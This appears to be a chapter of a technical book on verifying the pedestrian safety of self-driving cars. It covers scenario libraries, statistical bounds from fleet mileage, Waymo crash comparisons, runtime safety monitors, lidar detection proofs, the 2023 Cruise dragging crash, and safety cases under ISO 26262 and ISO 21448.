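Passing every test in a library does not show that a car is safe in situations outside it. One way to look for gaps, which Waymo uses as a first step, is to combine every type of road user with every starting place and movement, then remove the combinations that cannot lead to a conflict or lie outside the operational design domain. This method finds combinations that nobody has seen yet, but only among the road users, starting places and movements that someone has listed.

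Engineers can measure the remaining gaps by comparing the library with new events. Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that there would otherwise have been a collision. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Almost half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Kusano and colleagues point out that the library already covered most of the events. But Waymo had been testing on public roads for more than ten years, so a developer with less experience should expect larger gaps.

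Waymo has since added the missing scenarios, so the 25% figure is out of date. To measure how much the additions helped, Waymo would need to check the library against new events. If the library covered all of the next 300, Waymo could be 95% confident that it was missing less than about 1% of such events.

Engineers can estimate the chance that the next event will be of an unrecorded type, without waiting for new events, by using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. They sort the events they have into types, count the types that occurred exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of events. If 21 types appeared once among 419 events, the estimated chance would be about 5%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, and it applies only to the streets and seasons in which they collected the events. It also doesn't measure how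 dangerous the missing types are.

Both estimates also depend on the simulator. Waymo's 419 cases include only those in which the simulated car collided. If a simulator wrongly shows the car missing a child, the list omits that case, and the library looks more complete than it is.

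## Estimating safety from miles driven

On public roads, a self-driving car meets pedestrians whom no engineer thought to simulate, and it meets each kind as often as it would in ordinary use. But serious collisions are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before anyone can estimate how often it causes them.

### A record without deaths

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and deaths occur independently at an average rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of no death in one mile is 1 − *λ*, so the chance of none in *n* miles is (1 − *λ*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*λn*) when *λ* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *λn* = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a record with no deaths would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the rate. The earlier example of 300 new events, all covered by Waymo's library,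 used the same rule.

To show that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, 3/*n* must be no higher than the human rate. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives the US rate for all road deaths in 2025, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the rate for the first half of 2026. The pedestrian rates come from *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the association of US state road-safety offices.

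| US deaths | Rate per 100 million vehicle miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 2025 | 1.10 | 273 million |
| Everyone, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Pedestrians, 2024 | 0.220 | 1.36 billion |
| Pedestrians, 2025 | 0.203 | 1.48 billion |

The required distance grows as human driving gets safer, and it also depends on which count of pedestrian deaths one uses. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) puts pedestrian deaths in 2025 at 6,529, while Jackson and colleagues project 6,732 from state data. The lower count would raise the last figure to 1.52 billion miles.

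A single pedestrian death raises the upper bound to 4.74/*n*, so the fleet needs 2.3 billion miles. A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers, killing 20% fewer pedestrians per mile, would typically have to drive about 34 billion miles to show with the same confidence that it was any safer. It would kill about 56 pedestrians over that distance.

The argument that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before self-driving cars go on sale comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND. They calculated that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

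Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo's fleet had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271.3 million by June, or about 17 million a month. At that pace, the fleet would reach 1.48 billion miles in about six years. However, the cars drove these miles among the public with paying passengers, so the miles cannot supply the evidence Kalra and Paddock wanted before the cars were released.

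For now, even zero pedestrian deaths would be little evidence that a self-driving fleet is safer than human drivers. At the 2025 rate, human drivers would kill 0.55 pedestrians on average over 271.3 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 58% chance of killing none over that distance.

### Seven crashes that injured pedestrians

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates with those of human drivers takes fewer miles. Waymo publishes its crash counts for miles driven with no human driver on board, next to an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the figures through June 2026. The intervals are a simple calculation from Waymo's counts, assuming the human estimates are exact.

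| Crashes in which | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| A pedestrian collision caused injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| A cyclist collision caused injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The seven pedestrian crashes should include the one in Santa Monica. Chance is a very poor explanation for a gap between 7 and 93. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* had already found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian crashes at 56.7 million miles.

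A 93% reduction in injury crashes does not imply a 93% reduction in deaths. Jackson and colleagues report that about 10% of US pedestrian crashes in 2024 were fatal, so 100 crashes by human drivers might kill ten people. Suppose a self-driving car brakes in time for almost everyone but, rarely, fails to detect someone. It might have only seven crashes where human drivers have 100, but all at full speed. If four of them were fatal, deaths would fall by 60%. Waymo's low count of serious injuries is evidence against this pattern, though that count covers all road users and rests on three crashes. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

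### How Waymo estimates the human figure

The estimate of 93 is as important as the count of seven. To produce it, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the company's cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, they divide the human injury rate by 0.68. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most.

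For Waymo, they count the injury crashes it has to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records also omit vehicles that were not touched. If a pedestrian jumped clear of a Waymo car and another vehicle hit her, the crash would not be among the seven.

The correction for unreported crashes has little effect on the estimated reduction. Without it, the human figure would fall from 93 to 63, and the reduction would still be 89%. The true correction for pedestrians in these cities may differ from the national average for all injury crashes, but no plausible value would eliminate the difference between human drivers and the self-driving cars.

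Location matters more. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and a 71% reduction in Phoenix, even though its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix. The percentage reduction depends as much on the local human crash rate as on Waymo's.

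For the same reason, national rates are a poor guide to the streets where Waymo drives. Figures from Jackson and colleagues imply about one police-reported pedestrian crash per 47 million miles across the US. Waymo's benchmark, before the correction, is one per 4.3 million miles. City crashes are less often fatal than rural ones, but the human death rate on Waymo's streets could still be well above the national average. If so, its cars would need fewer than 1.48 billion miles to show that they match it.

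Time of day has a similar effect. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million Waymo miles with human driving at the same hours in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night. Human drivers with the same mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, with a 95% interval of 77% to 88%.

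This adjustment is fair for estimating what would happen if human drivers made the same trips. It also raises the benchmark crash rate, partly because more people drive drunk or tired at night, and a city might reasonably want a robotaxi to match a sober, attentive driver. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its simulated tests, but says it cannot calculate a benchmark crash rate for real ones because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

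The pedestrian result would hold against a much stricter benchmark. If attentive drivers had only a third of the average rate, they would still have 31 pedestrian injury crashes over Waymo's distance, about twice the upper limit of 14.4 on Waymo's count. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear. Insurance claims give some idea of how much a better comparison group changes the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles than for all human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars.

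### Independent checks and missing mileage

The most useful independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

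The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 90%, because it includes crashes without injuries and covers an earlier period. IIHS did not announce a separate result for pedestrians, so its study supports Waymo's overall safety record more than the 93% figure for pedestrians.

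Nobody can do the same for the other operators, because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. Without the mileage, researchers cannot tell whether either company's cars were safer than human drivers. Regulators should require companies to report mileage, since they already have it.

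*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works without the missing mileage by comparing the kinds of crash that self-driving cars and human drivers have. This can show that a smaller share of self-driving cars' crashes involve only one vehicle, but not whether self-driving cars crash less. Jang also found that companies record the driver of a driverless car differently in the federal data. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "none" between 2021 and 2024 therefore finds almost only Waymo crashes (455 of 456).

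Empty cars also distort the comparison. More than half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by as much as injuries. Empty cars hardly affect the comparison for pedestrian injuries, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as a full one.

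Another weakness of the reports is that the operators write the descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how the operators described the crashes, which is a good reason to rely on measured data when judging who hit whom.

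### New streets

A safety record applies only to the kind of driving that produced it. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and the cities it covers have no appreciable snow. With *n* = 0 miles in snow, the bound 3/*n* is infinite, and dry miles in Phoenix do not lower it.

In a new city with a similar pedestrian benchmark, about 0.34 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars need to drive almost 9 million miles without a pedestrian injury crash to show parity from local data alone. Atlanta, the newest city in the comparison, had reached 8.6 million by June. Success in five cities is a good reason to expect success in a sixth if its streets and weather are similar, but somebody has to check that they are.

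Crash counts also omit dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, mentions reports of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses. A car can do this a hundred times without a crash if no child is crossing, but each time it breaks a rule meant to protect children. Engineers can count such violations long before there are enough injuries to compare.

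### New software and the case against mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that developers cannot validate a self-driving car by driving it, because no test fleet could confirm the target the researchers proposed, one fatal accident per billion hours. They added that each new version of the planning software would need about as many new miles, since other road users react to how the car drives.

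Waymo's record does little to answer the first objection. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate below one fatal accident per billion hours requires 3 billion hours without one, or 90 billion miles at an average of 30 mph. Waymo has driven 0.3% of that. It has shown a much weaker claim, which Kalra and Paddock's argument left open, that a large reduction in common injuries compared with ordinary drivers can be detected within tens of millions of miles. This result is still valuable for pedestrians, and no proof or simulation could have established it.

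The objection about software is harder to answer because Waymo's figures combine every release since 2020. Waymo responds that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the total by release would leave too few crashes to compare. Both points are true, but the second also means that the record provides little evidence about the safety of the version now on the road.

Suppose a new release drives 17 million miles in a month and doubles the risk of injuring a pedestrian. At Waymo's average rate, the old software would be expected to have 0.44 pedestrian-injury crashes over that distance, and the new release 0.88. There is a 42% chance that the new release would have none, so the engineers would probably not notice. If it were as dangerous as an average human driver, they would expect about six crashes and would almost certainly notice, but only after several people had been hurt.

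The combined record is better evidence about how Waymo decides what to release. If its checks had often let through very dangerous software, the total would probably be higher than seven. This gives some reason to trust the next release if Waymo applies the same checks and the change is of a familiar kind. A completely redesigned perception system would weaken that inference, even if the car kept the same name and drove the same streets.

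## Checking the car's decisions while it drives

The miles a fleet has driven on older versions of its software are weak evidence that a version released last month is safe. Many designers therefore add a second, much simpler program that can overrule the driving software and does not have to change with each release.

### A simple monitor for a complex planner

The simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, uses one system to complete the trip and another to keep it safe. In a car, neural networks propose an action, and a runtime monitor tests it against a safety condition. The car carries out the action if it passes and brakes if it fails, so engineers have to verify only the monitor and the braking. The safety module of Pek and colleagues works this way and computes a new stopping manoeuvre in each cycle.

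KeYmaera X can produce such a monitor from a proof. The verified model is too slow to run in a car because it contains open choices and continuous motion. A method called ModelPlex therefore converts it, before the car drives, into a formula that needs only arithmetic. For passive safety, the main part of the monitor that Mitsch and colleagues obtained is

|*v*| ≤ *V* ∧ (*a* = −*b* ∨ (*s* = 0 ∧ *a* = 0) ∨ (*a* = *A* ∧ *distance* > *margin*)).

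The monitor checks that the pedestrian does not exceed the assumed top speed and that the car brakes fully, stays at rest, or has enough room to accelerate. The proof gives the required distance, which is 14.9 m for a car at 10 m/s and a pedestrian limited to 2 m/s. Engineers do not need to know why a neural network produced a command for the monitor to check it. If the network outputs a command to accelerate when someone is 14 m away, the monitor rejects it and the car brakes.

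The monitor also checks the proof's assumptions. If someone 15 m away runs at the car at 5 m/s, the first condition fails and the car brakes immediately. It still hits the runner, but at 1.7 m/s instead of the 4.7 m/s if it had accelerated for one more cycle. Another monitor can compare the car's actual motion with the model. After 0.2 seconds of braking at 6 m/s², the car should be 1.2 m/s slower. If it has slowed by only 0.4 m/s, the road is probably icy and the proved margin is too short.

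RSS can also serve as the filter's condition. The filter then calculates whether the car is too close to anyone and, if so, limits the planner to the proper response. But a filter enforces only the rule that engineers put into it. In the earlier RSS example, a filter that used the 50 cm ball would let the car keep its speed towards the woman beside its path, while a passive-safety monitor would make it brake.

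### When the monitor and the planner share a detector

All these monitors take the pedestrian's position as an input. If that position comes from the same perception system the planner uses, and the system fails to detect her, the monitor misses her too and approves a plan that would hit her.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, fitted a small electric car with a monitor that computes where the car could go and compares this with a pedestrian's predicted path. Each check takes about 0.3 seconds. They tested the system in an indoor arena, using one camera and one YOLOv3 network to supply the pedestrian's position to both the monitor and the program that decided whether to brake. This is a weakness because an error in that position would affect both.

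The two programs also shared errors in distance. The software estimated a pedestrian's distance from the width of the detected box, assuming that everyone is 0.47 m wide. A child 0.3 m wide standing 10 m away would therefore appear to be almost 16 m away. With that distance as input, the monitor could approve braking that started too late, even if its calculation was correct.

A monitor that shares the car's perception system is still worth having, because it can catch planning errors. In the Apollo track tests, only one of the six unsafe runs began with a missed detection. But the developer cannot count the monitor as protection against missed detections.

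### A lidar check with proved limits

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues gave the car's safety system its own way of detecting obstacles. To avoid a collision, the system needs only the distance to an obstacle and the part of the road it blocks, not whether it is a pedestrian or a bicycle. The changing labels in the Tempe crash would therefore not have affected such a system.

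They analysed Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that uses geometry instead of a neural network. A lidar sends out laser beams one above another. On flat ground, a line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is level. If one beam lands on the ground and the next hits a person's legs, the line slopes upwards. The algorithm reports an obstacle when the slope changes by more than a threshold, which they set at 10°.

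For example, suppose a lidar 2.18 m above the road sends one beam to the ground 19.5 m away, and a child is standing at 20 m. The next beam hits her leg 6 cm up. The line between the two points rises 6 cm over half a metre, a slope of about 7°, which is too shallow for the algorithm to report an obstacle. The beam after that hits her 18 cm up, directly above the previous point, so the slope is now 90° and the algorithm reports an obstacle. Only the first of these two beams would hit a 10 cm high brick in the same place, so the algorithm would miss it.

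Bansal and colleagues generalise this example by proving that the algorithm detects an obstacle exactly when two beams hit it, or when one beam hits it and the slope exceeds the threshold. Extensions cover sloping surfaces, hills, obstacles raised off the ground and small errors in measured distance. With the lidar used for Waymo's public dataset, the smallest height that guaranteed detection was under half a metre at every distance up to 75 m.

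The theorem has three conditions:

- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range must return a strong enough signal. Rain, fog, smoke and dust can break this condition, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 m this means about 17 cm.
- At least one beam must land on the ground in front of the obstacle. For the main lidar, this rules out anything closer than 6.7 m, so the car needs other sensors lower down.

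Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the theorem to apply and posed a risk of collision. According to an automatic check, the algorithm adequately detected 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. In 153 cases the human-drawn box was larger than the real object or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two parts.

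This is a very good result for clear weather, but it does not establish a miss rate for pedestrians. The dataset labels the same object again in every frame, so the 7,565 labels represent far fewer objects, and the study gives no separate count for pedestrians. It also counted only misses, which an algorithm can avoid by reporting obstacles everywhere, so a developer needs to know the false alarm rate before connecting this one to the brakes.

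Even on a clear day, the guarantee doesn't cover every pedestrian. A person lying in the road may be only 25 cm high, which is below the minimum height for guaranteed detection at long range. Someone against the bumper is too close to be covered. The algorithm also doesn't have to detect anyone completely hidden by another obstacle. That is reasonable for people behind a wall, but a child can run out from behind a van, so the car still needs the speed limits for hidden pedestrians.

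Developers can use the proved limits to find these gaps, which they can't do with a neural network's miss rate. If the car can detect a 30 cm obstacle only within a certain distance, engineers can calculate the highest speed at which it can stop for one. The algorithm runs in 40 ms on a single processor core. Bansal and colleagues left for later work the question of how to integrate it into a car, including what the car should do when the lidar and network results conflict.

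### Guards that need learning themselves

Lidar geometry cannot be used to distinguish a plastic bag from a toddler, so a practical monitor may need some machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept this but try to make the safety argument depend on machine learning as little as possible. They propose layers of "guards", where the first may use a neural network to perceive the street and a simpler or differently built guard checks the first. The last guard should be conventional software that engineers understand completely.

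They list four ways to rely less on a guard's perception. Diversity means building detectors differently, so that they are less likely to miss the same person. Defence in depth adds further layers to catch the failures that get through. With explanations, a network gives reasons that another program can check. For example, a network that reports "road clear" might also mark the road surface it has identified, so that a lidar program could test whether that surface is flat. A micro-ODD narrows the claim engineers make about perception, for example to dry daylight on a single type of road. None of these rules out failures with a common cause, so the developer still has to measure how often the layers fail together.

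Such checks are harder to build for driving systems that use a single end-to-end network. A monitor can easily test a proposed path, but it also needs people's positions, which the network may never output. Developers can train the network to output detected objects as well, but these may share the path's errors because both come from the same network. A separate perception system avoids this problem but requires more sensors and computing and causes more false alarms.

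Waymo keeps a separate check on its driving model. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate. In 2025 Waymo described a validation layer that verifies the paths its generative model produces, and Waymo (2026) calls this layer independent and "AI-based". It therefore differs from the small, fully verified monitor of the simplex architecture. To judge how well the layer protects pedestrians, an outsider would need to know which sensors and networks it shares with the driving model, and how often it catches a dangerous path.

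Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes perception split into two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each of which builds a complete model of the surroundings. If one channel misses a pedestrian, the other can protect her only if it does not fail for the same reason.

Mobileye also argues that a long average time between failures is not enough, because people expect a driver to avoid recklessness too. According to *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a summary of the company's paper, the developer must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. This disclosure would be particularly useful for pedestrians because it would reveal the assumed walking speeds and the exceptions that determine whom the filter protects.

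Nvidia has published its own collision-avoidance rules, Safety Force Field. In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye accused Nvidia of copying RSS. Their dispute is about the formulas, and either set of rules can protect only people the car's perception system detects.

### False alarms and hard braking

A monitor checks the car's actions so often that even a tiny error rate can cause many unnecessary stops. At ten checks a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one safe action in a million stops the car about once every 28 hours. If it prevents one collision every 10,000 hours, it causes about 360 unnecessary stops for each collision it prevents.

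Those stops can hurt people. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, cites workplace-safety records that TechCrunch obtained, which show that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Zoox drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, at almost any speed, when the system wrongly detected something on the road. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that one Waymo test driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

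Sudden braking also puts people outside the car at risk. US regulators opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind (The Washington Times, 2024).

These reports do not show whether a monitor or the main driving software applied the brakes, and they lack the mileage needed to calculate an injury rate. Some of the braking may also have been justified. Richman describes a Waymo car that braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver sprained their neck and missed 175 days of work. That injury is better than hitting a child, but a car that had approached more slowly might have avoided both.

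Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two detections before the monitor brakes. At 11 m/s and ten checks a second, the car travels 1.1 m further before braking, and engineers can add that distance to the margin. Uber's software in the Tempe crash waited a full second with no allowance for the delay. A monitor can also brake gently at the first detection and fully at the second, if the margin is large enough.

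### A pedestrian under the car

The simplex architecture relies on the car always having a safe action to fall back on. For a car approaching a pedestrian, that action is usually braking. After a collision, the safe action is less obvious, because the car may block an ambulance if it stays stopped or injure someone underneath if it moves.

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath. The most detailed account is in a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), which contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two documents into one timeline and advises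 readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane after 2.6 seconds in it. The robotaxi has accelerated to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the next lane. |
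| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is moving at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m ahead. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | It stops on top of her. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. |

The robotaxi's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. However, the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. The police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

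Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with the robotaxi's recorded speeds. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 m from the point where it later hit her. Even with a one-second delay before braking at 5 m/s², it would have stopped in about 14 m. Exponent's conclusion is plausible for a human driver, who may need two or three seconds to respond to a surprise at night.

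After the impact, the software correctly registered a collision and used its latest tracking data to work out which side of the car had been hit. Because the car's body blocked most of the lidar's view of the woman, the lidar detected only her raised leg. The leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. This meant the car was to pull over into the outermost lane, rather than make an emergency stop and stay there as it would have after a frontal impact.

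The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because her body resisted its movement and made the wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Koopman notes that the car could otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

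Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed. Cruise had designed the car to pull over because this normally reduces risk. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, writing that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

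Three versions of "do not accelerate toward pedestrians" give different verdicts on this drive.

| Rule | While she crossed the robotaxi's lane | While the robotaxi dragged her |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate toward a pedestrian whom the software is tracking | Broken | Satisfied, because it was tracking no pedestrian |
| G(*c* > 0 → *a* ≤ 0), using her true position | Broken | Satisfied, because the gap was already zero and could not shrink |
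| Passive safety, using her true position | Satisfied | Broken |

A monitor that enforced the first rule would have flagged the car speeding up towards a woman in a crosswalk, which Koopman considers inconsistent with California law. It would not have flagged the car moving off with her underneath. Knowing her true position would not have fixed the second rule, because its formula depends only on whether the gap is shrinking. Passive safety correctly forbids moving off with a person under the car, but a monitor can enforce it only if a sensor detects that person. The lidar algorithm of Bansal and colleagues could not have detected her, because she was much closer than its minimum distance.

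Engineers can require the car to stay still after any contact with something that might be a person until a human has checked around and beneath it. This rule works even if the car cannot locate the pedestrian. The Cruise car's collision sensor had already detected the contact, and its software had a rule to treat anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Koopman recommends waiting at least for remote staff, who connected to this car within five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. Waiting will sometimes leave a robotaxi blocking a lane after it has hit a traffic cone, but a few minutes of blocked traffic is much less harmful than dragging someone. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets, which may help explain the car's design.

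## Assembling and judging the safety case

Before regulators accept a car, its developer has to justify hundreds of design decisions in a safety case, including the decision to keep the car still after a collision. The law firm Sidley calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft UN rules on automated driving and describes it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims, and they need the closest reading. For example, an argument would be wrong if it used a correct braking proof, which is good evidence about a planner, as evidence about a detector.

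### A small case for urban crossings

A safety case might claim that "the risk to pedestrians at urban crossings is acceptably low". In this example, with invented figures, the car drives at up to 40 km/h on city streets without snow or ice. "Acceptably low" means that the moving car touches a pedestrian on at most one in 100 million occupied approaches. An approach is occupied if somebody is on or near the crossing.

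At two occupied crossings per mile, a target of one collision per 100 million occupied crossings allows 0.02 collisions per million miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's cities is about 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's record is 0.026. Both figures include crashes at all types of location. The target is therefore strict but realistic. A target of one in 10 million would allow 0.2 collisions per million miles, more than half the human rate.

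The car follows a passive-safety rule that assumes pedestrians move no faster than 3 m/s, allows a metre for errors in their position, and assumes there is a person at the edge of every blind area. A runtime monitor enforces the rule.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What must hold on the street |
|---|---|---|
| The rule prevents every contact while the car is moving | Machine-checked proof for a model of the car | The other four sub-claims |
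| The monitor enforces the rule | Proof that the code matches the model, and fault tests on the hardware | The computer runs the code correctly, and no other software can overrule it |
| The car brakes at 5 m/s² or more within half a second | Track tests with wet roads, worn tyres and full loads | Roads in service are no more slippery than the test surfaces |
| Perception reports everyone in view within stopping range, to within a metre | Recorded approaches with a separate record of where people were, and a proof about the lidar check | The recordings resemble the streets, and lidar beams return a strong enough signal |
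| Pedestrians move no faster than 3 m/s | Video measurements at crossings in the same city | People at these crossings move like those in the videos |

A reviewer should first check that the last four sub-claims establish everything the theorem assumes. If the theorem also assumes that the car measures its own speed to within 0.5 m/s, this case is incomplete, because no sub-claim covers the speed sensor.

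### Combining proof, tests, mileage and monitoring

The proof means that a moving car can touch a pedestrian only if at least one assumption *A*ᵢ fails. Therefore

P(collision) ≤ Σ P(*A*ᵢ fails) · P(collision | *A*ᵢ fails).

Engineers estimate the first factor from measurements and the second from scenario tests in which they break the assumption on purpose, for example by running a dummy across the road at 5 m/s.

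| Assumption | Fails on one approach in | Then leads to a collision one time in | Collisions per billion approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception reports everyone within stopping range | 10 million | 20 | 5 |
| Position errors stay within a metre | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| The brakes perform as assumed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Nobody exceeds 3 m/s | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 |
| The monitor works | 100 million | 10 | 1 |

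The total is 10 per billion, or one in 100 million, so the case just meets its target. Missed detections account for half of it. If perception instead missed a pedestrian once in a million approaches, the total would rise to 55 per billion. Halving the number of brake failures would lower the original total by only 5%.

The second factor is easy to underestimate. Rain makes roads slippery and also degrades cameras, so engineers who test weak brakes only with perfect perception will record too few collisions. They need to test the failure of each assumption under the conditions that cause it in real driving.

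The miss rate is the hardest figure to support. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate below one in 10 million takes 30 million occupied approaches without a miss, each with a separate record of where people were. Nobody will collect that much data before launch. Multiplying the miss rates of two detectors, each about one in 3,200, would reach that target only by again assuming that their misses are independent. A developer could more honestly claim less at first, perhaps by limiting the car to lower speeds until there is more evidence.

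Once the fleet is in service, the developer can check the safety case's assumptions as well as count collisions. Suppose the cars make a million occupied approaches a day. If the safety case is right, they will have about one collision every 100 days, so it could take years to notice that the rate had doubled. The brakes will fall short of their assumed performance ten times a day, and a rise to 20 would be obvious within a week.

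Engineers call such measurements safety performance indicators. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises an October 2026 paper in which the European Commission tested several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Pedestrians need their own indicators because headway covers only the vehicle in front. The car's log also has no entry for a pedestrian the car missed, so routine monitoring is least likely to reveal the largest risk in the example.

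### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken brake sensor or an error in the monitor's code. Developers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could control it, and the grade determines how rigorous their work must be. The standard recommends formal verification of software at the two highest of its four safety levels but never requires it.

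ISO 21448 covers harm from a system in which nothing has broken. It divides scenarios into known and unknown, hazardous and harmless, and developers are expected to shrink both hazardous groups. Investigators found no sensor or system fault behind the Tempe crash, so a developer could follow ISO 26262 carefully and still build a car that fails in this way. In EU law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also distinguishes functional safety, which concerns faults, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a fault, such as missed detection.

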